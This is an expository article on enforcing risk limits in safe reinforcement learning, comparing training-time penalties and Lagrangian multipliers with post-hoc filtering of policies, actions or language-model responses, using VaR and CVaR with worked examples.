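# Post-hoc constraint enforcement in distributional and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

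## Risk constraints and the two ways to enforce them

Post-hoc constraint enforcement limits the harm a trained decision-making system can do. Developers train the system first, then test what it produces against a risk limit and use only what passes. The technique is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It is mainly of interest when a system performs well on average but very badly in a small share of runs. The main alternative is to build the limit into training by subtracting a risk penalty from the reward.

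### The decision problem

At each step, a reinforcement-learning system observes a state (such as a delivery robot's position and surroundings), takes an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

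Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number. Each step also carries a cost, a measure of harm separate from the reward, and the cost of an episode is the total over its steps. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, give the standard form of the problem:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where d is the limit. The technical name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. Practical algorithms often discount later rewards and costs by a factor γ slightly below 1 per step; the worked examples here leave discounting out.

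Designers put large negative rewards on accidents, but Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that this makes it even harder to write a reward function, can lead to irrational behaviour, and leaves it unclear what the algorithm is optimising. A separate cost lets the designer state the acceptable level of harm directly.

The standard form constrains only the mean cost, but a policy has a distribution of costs because episodes differ in their starting state, the noise in the environment and the policy's own random choices. Suppose a delivery robot's episode costs 0 with probability 90%, 50 with probability 8% and 200 with probability 2%. The mean is 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 200 = 8. The policy satisfies a mean limit of 10, although one episode in ten costs at least five times the limit. A second policy that costs exactly 9 every time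 also satisfies it, but the optimiser will choose the first if it earns slightly more return. Yang and colleagues object to mean constraints because, of two policies that satisfy the limit, the one with the higher return is chosen however much more variable its costs are.

### Measuring the tail

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) replaces the mean cost with a general risk measure ρ, a function that turns a distribution into a single number, and requires ρ(cost) ≤ d. Most methods in this field fit that template but differ in ρ, and the same policy can pass or fail depending on which ρ is used.

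Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. For a tail share α, the fraction of worst outcomes of interest, and a random episode cost C,

VaR_α(C) = the smallest z such that P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α.

For the robot and α = 10%, the VaR is 0 because 90% of episodes have zero cost. Finance texts usually quote the confidence level 1 − α instead, so their "90% VaR" is the VaR at α = 10% here. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, which caps the probability of exceeding some cost. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that VaR_α(C) ≤ d holds exactly when P(C > d) ≤ α.

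VaR does not depend on how bad the tail is. If the robot's 200 becomes 20,000, the mean rises from 8 to 404, but the VaR of the worst 10% stays at 0. VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. Lowering α from 10% to 9.9% raises the robot's VaR from 0 to 50.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du.

The robot's worst 10% of episodes consists of the 8% with a cost of 50 and the 2% with a cost of 200, so its CVaR is (4 + 4)/0.10 = 80. Lowering α from 10% to 9.9% raises the CVaR only slightly, to 80.3.

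A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above VaR. Yang and colleagues use this formula, which works for continuous distributions. Here, however, every outcome is at or above the VaR of 0, so the shortcut returns the plain mean of 8, a tenth of the correct figure. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that the probability mass straddling the boundary must be split. The worst 5% of the robot's episodes then consists of the 2% at 200 and 3 of the 8 percentage points at 50, which gives a CVaR of (4 + 1.5)/0.05 = 110.

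There is a second formula for CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which handles the splitting automatically:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[(C − t)⁺]/α }

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number t acts as a threshold, and the second term charges for the average excess above it. For the robot, t = 0 gives 0 + 8/0.10 = 80, and t = 50 gives 50 + 3/0.10 = 80; every value in between gives 80 as well. At t = 100 the expression is 120, and at t = −10 it is 170. The formula is popular because it replaces a calculation on a sorted tail with an ordinary expectation and one extra variable, which an optimiser can adjust together with the policy. VaR comes out as a by-product, since it is one of the minimising values of t.

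The table applies several measures to the robot's policy.

| Measure of episode cost | Value | Limit 5 | Limit 25 | Limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | fails | passes | passes |
| VaR, worst 10% | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| VaR, worst 5% | 50 | fails | fails | passes |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 80 | fails | fails | passes |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 110 | fails | fails | fails |
| Maximum | 200 | fails | fails | fails |

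A limit on the mean can be stricter than the same limit on VaR. When the limit is 5, the policy fails on its mean but passes on the VaR of the worst 10% of outcomes.

The first five rows of the table are all cases of one family, the distortion risk measures. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, define such a measure as a weighted average of quantiles,

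R_ψ(C) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dψ(p),

where F⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the cost and the weights ψ sum to 1. Equal weight on all quantiles gives the mean, all the weight on one quantile gives VaR, and equal weight on the top share α gives CVaR. Mixtures are allowed: half the weight spread evenly and half on the worst 10% gives the robot a risk of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 80 = 44. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, use a similar reweighting on the distribution of whole-episode rewards, with an added utility function, to train policies directly.

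A more formal argument for CVaR over VaR is that CVaR is a coherent risk measure and VaR is not. Rigter lists the four axioms that a coherent measure satisfies: a cost that is never larger than another is never riskier; a guaranteed saving lowers the risk by that amount; scaling all costs scales the risk by the same factor; and the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates the last axiom. In the robot example, each of two independent deliveries has a VaR of 0 for the worst 10%, but both are free of cost only 81% of the time, so the VaR of their total is 50. The CVaR of the total is 115, which is below the sum of the separate CVaRs, 80 + 80.

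CVaR is not always the right choice. It depends on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest, and Sarykalin and colleagues warn that it may mislead without a good model of that tail. They also note that a trader may prefer VaR because someone else covers the losses beyond it, whereas the firm's owner has to pay them. The owner's position seems the relevant one for a safety limit.

### Learning a distribution instead of a mean

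All of these measures require an estimate of the cost distribution. A developer can get one by running the policy many times and tallying the costs, or by using a distributional critic.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy. This is a model that predicts, for a state s and an action a, the return that will follow. An ordinary critic predicts its mean. A distributional critic predicts its whole distribution, and the same design works for cost. Both rest on a recursion: what follows from here equals the reward now plus what follows from the next state. In the distributional version,

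Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ Z(S′, A′)

where Z is the random future return, R the immediate reward, and S′ and A′ the next state and action. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that this recursion is a contraction on distributions. Repeated updates for a fixed policy therefore converge.

A neural network cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so a common design has it output quantiles. Zhang and Weng describe the training step for one design, the implicit quantile network. After each observed transition, the algorithm draws random levels τ between 0 and 1 and gets the network's τ-quantiles for the current state and action. It does the same for the next state with newly drawn levels. For every pair of current and next quantiles, it computes the error as the reward plus the discounted next quantile, minus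 the current quantile. The loss weights an error by τ if the current prediction was too low and by 1 − τ if it was too high. At τ = 0.95, an underestimate counts 19 times as much as an overestimate of equal size, which pushes the prediction up until only about 5% of outcomes lie above it.

The critic estimates CVaR by averaging the quantiles in the worst share α, so the estimate depends on how finely it divides the distribution. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) places M quantiles at the levels (m − 0.5)/M, for m from 1 to M. With M = 10, only one level, 0.95, falls in the robot's worst tenth. The quantile at that level is 50, so even a perfectly trained critic would estimate CVaR as 50 instead of 80. With M = 100, it would estimate 80. Yang and colleagues describe an option that takes less computation, which is to learn only the mean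 and variance and assume the cost is Gaussian. The robot's cost has a standard deviation of about 31, so this method gives a CVaR of about 62. They acknowledge that the Gaussian version may underestimate the cost, and found that the quantile version controlled risk better in complex environments.

Training can also introduce errors. In an ablation for *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the noisy optimiser that worked well for the reward critics destabilised the cost critic, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and constraint violations. A critic's tail estimate is useful for guiding training, but a filter that relied on it alone would inherit its errors.

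### Whole episodes, single steps, and what nobody knows yet

So far the limit has applied to the total cost of an episode, but it can also apply to the cost of each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven common formulations. Some constrain totals and some constrain single steps; some apply in expectation and some with certainty. Small risks per step add up over an episode. If each of 100 steps independently carries a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in the episode is 63%. The probability of at least one accident is never larger than the expected number of accidents, so capping the expected number also caps the probability, though the cap is sometimes stricter than necessary.

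A limit on an episode's total cost that must hold with certainty can be converted exactly into a limit on each step. Wachi and colleagues do this by tracking the remaining budget. If the limit for an episode is 100 and the agent has already accumulated a cost of 60, the next step can add at most 40.

Tail measures translate less well. Static risk applies the measure once, to the episode total. Nested risk, often called dynamic risk, applies it at every step to the risk of what follows. Suppose the robot finds out halfway whether its corridor is blocked. There is a 90% chance that the corridor is clear and the cost is 0. If it is blocked, the cost is 50 with probability 80% and 200 with probability 20%. This is the same 90/8/2 distribution, so the static CVaR for the worst 10% is still 80. The nested CVaR is 200, because the worst 10% of outcomes in the blocked corridor all cost 200, and the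 blocked corridor is itself the worst 10% of cases from the start.

Both numbers are valid. Nested risk keeps judgements consistent over time, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that it is typically hard to interpret. Static risk is easy to explain, but it can require a policy that depends on what has already happened in the episode. Some definitions fall between the two. Yang and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if the CVaR of the future cost stays within the limit at every step. Under this definition, the robot meets a limit of 100 at the start but breaks it as soon as it finds the corridor blocked.

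*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step converges to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR. These counterexamples are relevant to any method that filters single actions to control risk over a whole episode.

The robot's 2% chance of a cost of 200 is randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), and further testing will not remove it. But a developer does not know the 2% figure and has to estimate it. After 20 test episodes there is still a 67% chance that no cost of 200 has turned up. This ignorance about the policy is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with data. The tail share α is a share of episodes, while the failure probability δ is the accepted chance that misleadingly favorable test data lead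 the procedure to pass a policy that breaks the limit, so the two are different even when both equal 10%. A certificate, meaning a bound on risk computed from data, needs both numbers.

### Penalise during training, or filter afterwards

Penalty-based training folds the limit into the objective:

maximise E[return] − λ (ρ(cost) − d)

where the weight λ is either fixed or a multiplier that the algorithm raises when the policy violates the limit and lowers otherwise. If ρ is the mean, this amounts to replacing the reward at each step with the reward minus λ times the cost, which ordinary algorithms can handle. Wachi and colleagues see this affinity as a reason why mean constraints are so common. CVaR does not split into steps in this way, so methods that penalise it usually rely on a distributional critic or on the minimum formula above. Some drop the limit and optimise the tail directly, as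 *Every minute counts* (2026) does with the CVaR of the return in a controller for wind-farm power. For returns, the worst outcomes are the low ones, so the average runs over the bottom of the distribution.

Post-hoc filtering leaves the trained model alone and accepts or rejects candidates. A candidate can be a policy, an action or a response.

Filtering whole policies is the simplest case. *ActiveEvidence* (2026) froze three policies, set a target risk in advance, and ran each policy on 500 new episodes. One policy exceeded its budget in 31 episodes, which gave an upper bound of 8.2% on its violation rate, and was rejected because that bound was above the target. The other two passed, with 13 and 8 violations and upper bounds of 4.1% and 2.8%. Their violation rates in later episodes were below those bounds. The test episodes have to resemble actual use. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) searches for conditions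 near the boundary of failure, but takes its calibration labels from the specified operating conditions because the search overrepresents rare stress cases.

A filter on actions works while the policy runs. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy that its users do not want to change and look for the least intrusive correction that meets a chance constraint. They prove that the best rule follows the existing policy except where switching to a fallback would reduce the probability of a violation by more than a threshold. Their theory treats every decision as a separate draw from a fixed distribution, so it covers the risk of each decision but not the total risk over an episode in which one action alters the next state.

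When the system is a language model, the candidates are its responses to a prompt. Chen and colleagues sample several responses, score each for toxicity with another model, and discard those that score above a cutoff. They set the cutoff using a sample of human ratings. If no responses remain, the system abstains from answering.

A penalty changes what the system learns, while a filter only restricts which learned policies are used. Suppose the CVaR of the worst 10% is limited to 50, and training without a penalty has produced the robot's policy (return 100, CVaR 80) and a more cautious one (return 60, CVaR 10). The filter rejects the first and accepts the second. Penalised training might have found a third policy that slows down near blind corners and achieves a return of 90 with a CVaR of 45. A filter cannot produce this policy from the original two, and without the cautious policy it would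 have had to abstain.

On the other hand, the penalised run could equally have ended with a CVaR of 55. The penalty depends on an estimate of risk, often from a critic trained on the same experience as the policy, so an error in that estimate affects the result. A filter can use held-out data, and it requires little information about how the candidate was produced. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) requires a policy that is already safe and some overlap between the actions that the old and new policies can take, but makes no other assumption about how developers trained the new one.

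Filtering does not prevent harm during training. If the robot learns in a real building, any collisions while it learns happen before the final test. Zhang and Weng observe that most penalty methods with adjustable multipliers also give no guarantee during learning, so the penalty's advantage here is smaller than it looks. Developers can avoid the problem by training in a simulator or on recorded data.

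Filtering an action also changes the states that follow. When a filter overrides the robot at one corner, the robot arrives at the next corner in a different state, perhaps one it rarely met in training. The network's weights stay the same, but the distribution of episode costs changes, so any claim about the total cost has to come from episodes run with the filter on.

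## Training with a penalty, and using the runs as candidates

Developers can combine penalties with filtering, because every penalised training run produces a policy that a filter can test. The filter can then select only from the policies that penalised training produces, which exclude some good ones.

### Fixed penalties

Training with a fixed weight λ maximises return − λ × risk. The limit d does not affect which policy scores highest, because subtracting λ × (risk − d) instead would add the same λd to every policy's score. The developer picks a weight, trains a policy, measures its risk, and tries another weight if the policy exceeds the limit or is needlessly cautious.

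This search can fail even when a suitable policy exists. Suppose the CVaR of the worst 10% of episode costs must be at most 25, and training could produce any of three policies.

| Policy | Return | CVaR of cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1.25 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 45 | 37.5 | 30 |

B has the highest return among the policies that meet the limit. It outscores A only if λ is above 40/26, about 1.54, and it outscores C only if λ is below 10/14, about 0.71. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the winner switches directly from A to C as λ passes 1.25. On a graph of return against CVaR, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which has a return of 67.5 at B's CVaR of 24. A weighted sum never selects a policy below such a line. A filter checks each policy against the limit separately.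 If all three are in its pool, it rejects A and picks B.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a continuous example of the same failure: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε, which lies between the two ends. With a fixed weight c, the penalised objective is cos x + c sin x, which is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an end. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2 and ignores the constraint, while a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is more cautious than necessary. The right weight does recover the constrained solution in convex problems, but training a neural network is not convex.

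The argument applies to penalties on the cost itself. If the penalty instead applies only to the excess over the limit, A loses 25λ, B and C lose nothing, and B scores highest for any λ above 1.6. But training then needs an accurate estimate of CVaR close to the limit, because a policy with an estimated CVaR of 24 receives no penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that finding a weight takes extra training runs. In one of their examples, the aim was to train a classifier with at least half of its connections removed. Bisection over penalty weights took five training runs, whereas a constrained method took one. Finally, they argue that a fixed penalty turns a requirement into a preference, so someone has to check compliance after training. This objection is much weaker when a filter does the checking and rejects whatever fails. They also acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the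 training data may fail on new data, so constrained training needs a check too.

### What fixed weights achieve in practice

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between return and mean cost on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots. In four tasks a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it runs as fast as possible under a speed limit. For each task they trained policies with 25 penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per weight. Every run used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 35 million steps.

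The resulting return–cost frontiers had quite different shapes. On the Circle task, return dropped sharply when the cost was pushed below about 20 but rose little when a higher cost was allowed. On Button, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. When a frontier flattens and then steepens, part of it lies below a straight line joining two of its points, just as B lies below the line from A to C. Some of that shape may come from averaging and smoothing over seeds that varied a lot.

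The weight that met a given limit also differed from task to task, so a weight that works on one task is a poor guess for the next. Differences in units do not fully explain the variation, because Spoor and colleagues had already rescaled the gradients to give reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1 in every task.

### Adjusting the weight during training

An algorithm can instead treat λ as a multiplier and adjust it after each batch of episodes:

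λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured risk − d))

where η is a step size. The developer states the limit in units of cost and no longer has to guess λ.

Suppose η = 0.01 in the three-policy example and training always finds the policy with the best score for the current λ. While that policy is A, λ rises by 0.25 per update. Once λ passes 1.25, training switches to C, and λ falls by 0.15 per update until A has the best score again. In the long run, training spends 37.5% of its updates on A and 62.5% on C, and the CVaRs of the policies it visits average exactly 25. Training never visits B, and the final policy is A or C depending on when training stops.

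A second reason real training oscillates is that policies take time to respond. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the update rule is what control engineers call an integral controller, because λ is a running sum of past violations. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost falls to the limit, λ is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious and λ then falls too far.

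The best-known remedy is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. With v for the current violation, measured risk minus d, it sets

λ = max(0, K_P × v + K_I × (sum of past v) + K_D × (latest change in v)).

The first term reacts to a violation at once and the third reacts to its trend, which should dampen the swings. The three gains K need tuning. An addition called anti-windup stops the sum from growing while λ is at its maximum, so that λ can come down promptly later. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reports that switching anti-windup off raised the average CVaR of cost in all three environments tested, although results for the five seeds overlapped.

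Spoor and colleagues compared the gradient rule and a PID controller with the fixed weight that looked best on the measured frontier. They ran ten seeds on each of the eight tasks, with two limits per task. The table shows some of the results as mean return / mean cost over the last 5% of training.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Gradient rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
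| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

The gradient rule kept the mean cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and the other two methods did so in 9 each. No method was consistently best. On Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. The PID controller might do better with other gains, since Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, without the derivative term. On Hopper, the gradient rule earned the same return under both limits, although the looser one let the cost rise from 25 to 358.

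Costs vary widely between the seeds behind these averages. The fixed weight on Half-Cheetah had a mean cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce policies that break it. Some methods that exceed the limit on average also produce policies that meet it, and a filter can select those.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replace the PID controller with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC starts the cost target at the policy's current cost and gradually lowers it to the limit, so λ does not jump at the start of training. It also uses an observer to estimate how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than λ, such as noise and the changing policy, and compensates for that part. On a racing-car task trained with PPO, the violation rate during training was 81% with the gradient rule, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC.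 With TD3, another training algorithm, the rates were 75%, 73% and 71%, so the benefit depends heavily on the training algorithm.

Adding a quadratic penalty on the violation to the multiplier term gives the augmented Lagrangian. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to limits that must hold in every state, using a neural network to output a multiplier for each state. The quadratic term responds to a violation immediately, while the multiplier lags. The quadratic term also helps with the three-policy problem. At λ = 0, a penalty of (ρ/2) × (excess over the limit)² is 312.5ρ for A and zero for B and C, so any ρ above 0.128 selects B. In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the augmented Lagrangian found the constrained solution at all eight values of ε they tried.

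### What the theory promises

The theory of multipliers is strongest for limits on mean cost. As Spoor and colleagues recount, Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning with such limits has no duality gap. Each λ gives a highest value of return − λ × (cost − d) that any policy can reach, and the lowest of these values over all λ equals the highest return that any policy can achieve within the limit. The result requires at least one policy whose mean cost is strictly below the limit.

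Randomisation makes this possible. Suppose that 50, 24 and 10 are the mean costs of A, B and C. At λ = 1.25, A and C both reach a value of 68.75, whereas B, the best single policy within the limit, has a return of only 60. A mixed policy could choose A with probability 37.5%, and C otherwise, at the start of each episode. Its mean cost would be exactly 25 and its return 68.75, which closes the gap.

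Borkar (2005) showed that the gradient rule brings the multiplier to its optimal value if the policy and critics learn fast enough to have effectively converged before each multiplier update. Practical algorithms update all of these together, before the policy and critics have converged.

Neither result shows that the last policy of a run is a good one. A and C are tied at the optimal multiplier of 1.25, but one breaks the limit and the other gives up 18.75 of achievable return. Only the mixture solves the problem. A developer who deploys the final checkpoint gets whichever policy training happened to reach. The duality result also applies to exact costs, but an algorithm has to estimate the violation from a finite batch of episodes. Borkar's result covers noisy costs and a learned critic, but it describes where training ends up in the long run and gives no guarantee after a fixed number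 of episodes.

### Limiting the tail during training

Hou and colleagues counted how often a policy that meets its limit on mean cost still has high costs in its worst episodes. They trained 175 policies using seven methods on five tasks, with a cost function designed to produce occasional spikes. Eighteen of the final policies met the mean limit, but the average cost of their worst 5% of episodes exceeded it. These tail estimates are coarse because each policy had 20 test episodes, so the worst 5% is a single episode.

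The paper's own method subtracts a penalty when five separately trained cost critics disagree about an action. The multiplier for the mean cost also scales this penalty, so the penalty is zero whenever the multiplier is zero. On the Ant task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates. A separate constraint would probably be a better way to limit the tail of the cost distribution.

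Replacing the mean with CVaR undermines the argument about mixtures. By the minimum formula for CVaR, the CVaR of a mixture that uses A with probability p is

min over t of { p × f_A(t) + (1 − p) × f_C(t) }

where f_A and f_C are the expressions that the formula minimises for A and C alone. A single t now has to serve both policies, so the result is at least p × CVaR(A) + (1 − p) × CVaR(C). In other words, CVaR is concave in mixtures: a mixture's CVaR is never below the weighted average and is often above it.

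Suppose A costs 50 in 20% of episodes and C costs 10 in 20% of episodes, with no cost otherwise. Their CVaRs for the worst 10% are 50 and 10, as before. In the mixture that uses A 37.5% of the time, 7.5% of episodes cost 50. The worst 10% consists of these and 2.5 percentage points at a cost of 10, which gives a CVaR of (3.75 + 0.25)/0.10 = 40, above the limit of 25. The mixture meets the limit only if it uses A at most 18.75% of the time. Its return is then at most 59.4, slightly less than B's, so in this case B is better than any mixture of A and C that meets the limit.

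Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, recover a duality result by applying the risk measure to the costs of single steps, pooled over all the steps a policy takes. They use optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Each is an expectation with one extra variable, t, to optimise. For a fixed t, the problem becomes an ordinary one with modified rewards and constraints on means, so the theory for means applies. The duality result is exact if, for every t in some region around the best one, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. Developers do not know this region in advance and have to search for t heuristically.

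The drawback is that the constraint no longer limits the total cost of an episode. Consider episodes of 100 steps in which an unsafe step costs 1. One policy makes every step unsafe in one episode out of ten and no steps unsafe in the others. Another has exactly 10 unsafe steps in every episode. Without discounting, 10% of steps are unsafe under both policies, so every risk measure on single steps has the same value for both. But each of the worst 10% of episodes costs 100 under the first policy and 10 under the second.

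The algorithm calls an ordinary reinforcement-learning solver for the current t and λ, runs the resulting policy, adjusts t and λ, and repeats. It finally returns a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, because the convergence theorem covers such a draw and not the last policy. The theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of iterations by up to 256, and any systematic error of the solver remains.

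In practice the method was very cautious. Its average cost was zero on four navigation tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for unconstrained PPO. The return fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on Button, although it rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on Push. Lee and colleagues averaged these figures over the last ten episodes, so a policy that incurs a cost in one episode out of five would still have an average cost of zero 11% of the time.

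Most practical methods constrain the CVaR of future cumulative cost and estimate it with a distributional critic. An influential example, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (first published by Yang and colleagues in 2021), subtracts λ times the critic's CVaR from the policy's objective and raises λ when that CVaR is above the limit. In the Gaussian version, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the predicted mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that a Gaussian can badly underestimate the tail. On one task, a Gaussian with the trained policy's mean and standard deviation put the chance of exceeding the limit at around one in a billion, while the actual rate was about two million times higher.

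In Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an error in the critic affects both the policy and the multiplier λ. If the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution, λ stays too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still uses the critic's CVaR to train the policy, but adjusts λ using the CVaR of the actual costs of recent episodes.

The same paper bounds the critic's error. If the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. The bound grows as α shrinks because the critic's errors might all fall in the tail. With δ = 5, CVaR could be off by 16 at α = 10% and by 50 at α = 1%. Developers cannot use the bound as a certificate, because calculating δ requires the true distribution.

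The new method kept the mean cost within the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested, while Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic exceeded it on one. However, mean costs are weak evidence about the tail, which both methods aim to control. In a driving simulator, none of the methods met the much tighter limit of 0.1.

Tangri and Calliess tested the tail of the cost distribution more directly. They allowed the cost to exceed its limit in at most 2% of episodes and counted how many of 30 seeds met this requirement over the second half of training.

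| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier on CVaR | 3% | 47% | 0% |
| Trust-region method with a CVaR critic | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |

A policy that truly met a CVaR limit at α = 2% would also meet the 2% requirement, so the failures come from training and estimation. Tangri and Calliess emphasize that the estimates are noisy. The relative variance of a CVaR estimate from N episodes is proportional to 1/(αN), so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 2% takes five times as many episodes for the same precision.

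The paper's own method, Canary, avoids estimating the tail by using Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of exceeding a limit using only the mean and standard deviation. To keep that chance to at most 2%, Canary requires the mean plus seven standard deviations to be below the limit. The bound holds for any distribution, but this requirement is often much stricter than necessary. On IcyLake, Canary earned a return of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the trust-region method.

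### Building a pool

A single run often misses its limit, so it makes sense to train several policies and use a filter to select among them. The obvious way to produce them is a sweep over penalty weights, but it is better to create variety deliberately. With perfect training, the sweep would produce only copies of A and C, and the other policies it produces in practice come from imperfect training.

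A developer can vary the limit and the risk level as well as the weight. For a final limit of 25, they might train against limits of 15, 20, 25 and 30, each with a constraint on the mean and on the CVaR of the worst 10% and 50%. Spoor and colleagues ask whether to train against a stricter limit than the one that matters, and a pool can include both. Runs that use penalties on the excess over the limit or augmented Lagrangians also belong in the pool because they can reach policies like B.

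It is worth training several seeds per setting because results vary so much between them. If each run independently produces an acceptable policy with probability q, K runs produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. In Tangri and Calliess's experiment, PPO with a multiplier on CVaR succeeded in 14 of 30 seeds on PointGoal. At that rate, three runs would include a success 85% of the time, and five runs 96% of the time. On EcoAnt, only one seed in 30 succeeded. Even ten runs would then include a success only 29% of the time, so changing the method is better than adding seeds.

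Saved checkpoints add candidates without further training. They are especially useful when the multiplier oscillates, because training then crosses the limit repeatedly and may pass through intermediate policies. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to behave alike, so a hundred of them add much less variety than a hundred separate runs.

A large pool needs pruning, preferably by a rule that does not depend on the risk measure. One policy dominates another if, for every level x, it is at least as likely to earn a return of x or more and no more likely to incur a cost above x, and at least one of these probabilities is strictly better for some x. The mean, VaR and CVaR of its cost are then no higher than the other policy's, and its expected return is no lower. The dominated policy can therefore be removed before applying a filter that uses these measures.

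Suppose the developer has three policies with identical returns. The first is the delivery robot's original policy, which has a cost of 0, 50 or 200 with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The second has a cost of 50 in 10% of episodes and 0 otherwise, and the third always has a cost of 9. The second dominates the first. Neither the second nor the third dominates the other, since the third always incurs some cost but never more than 9. The third would look worst if the developer compared only mean costs, which are 8, 5 and 9 respectively, but it is the only policy whose CVaR for the worst 10% is below 25.

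An algorithm can apply the same rule while it learns by keeping a set of policies, with their estimated return and cost distributions, and deleting only the dominated ones. In the A/B/C example, this set would keep B, which has a lower CVaR than A and a higher return than C. The set can become very large, because small estimation errors make distributions cross somewhere in the tail, so few policies dominate others. Developers may have to compare the distributions at only a few levels and ignore tiny differences. They should do this with training data and save the held-out episodes for the final test, which also has to account for the number of candidates.

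The filter can only choose from the candidates in the pool, so it cannot make up for a poor pool. If the pool contains only A and C, the filter picks C, whose return is 10 lower than B's.

### The cost of many runs

Each run in Spoor and colleagues' study took about 23 core-hours, so one run for each of the 25 weights takes 575 core-hours, and ten seeds per weight take 5,750. The multiplier adds little to a run. Ramirez and colleagues measured overheads of 1.6% and 5.2% in two small classification experiments. A sweep therefore appears to take 25 to 250 times as much compute as one constrained run.

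The difference is smaller in practice, because a constrained run also needs a suitable step size or gains, and its result depends on the seed. Ten constrained runs take about 230 core-hours and already form a pool of candidates. For a single known limit, they seem a better use of computing time than a sweep over fixed weights. Lee and colleagues' method needs more computation per run, since every update of t and λ requires approximately solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem.

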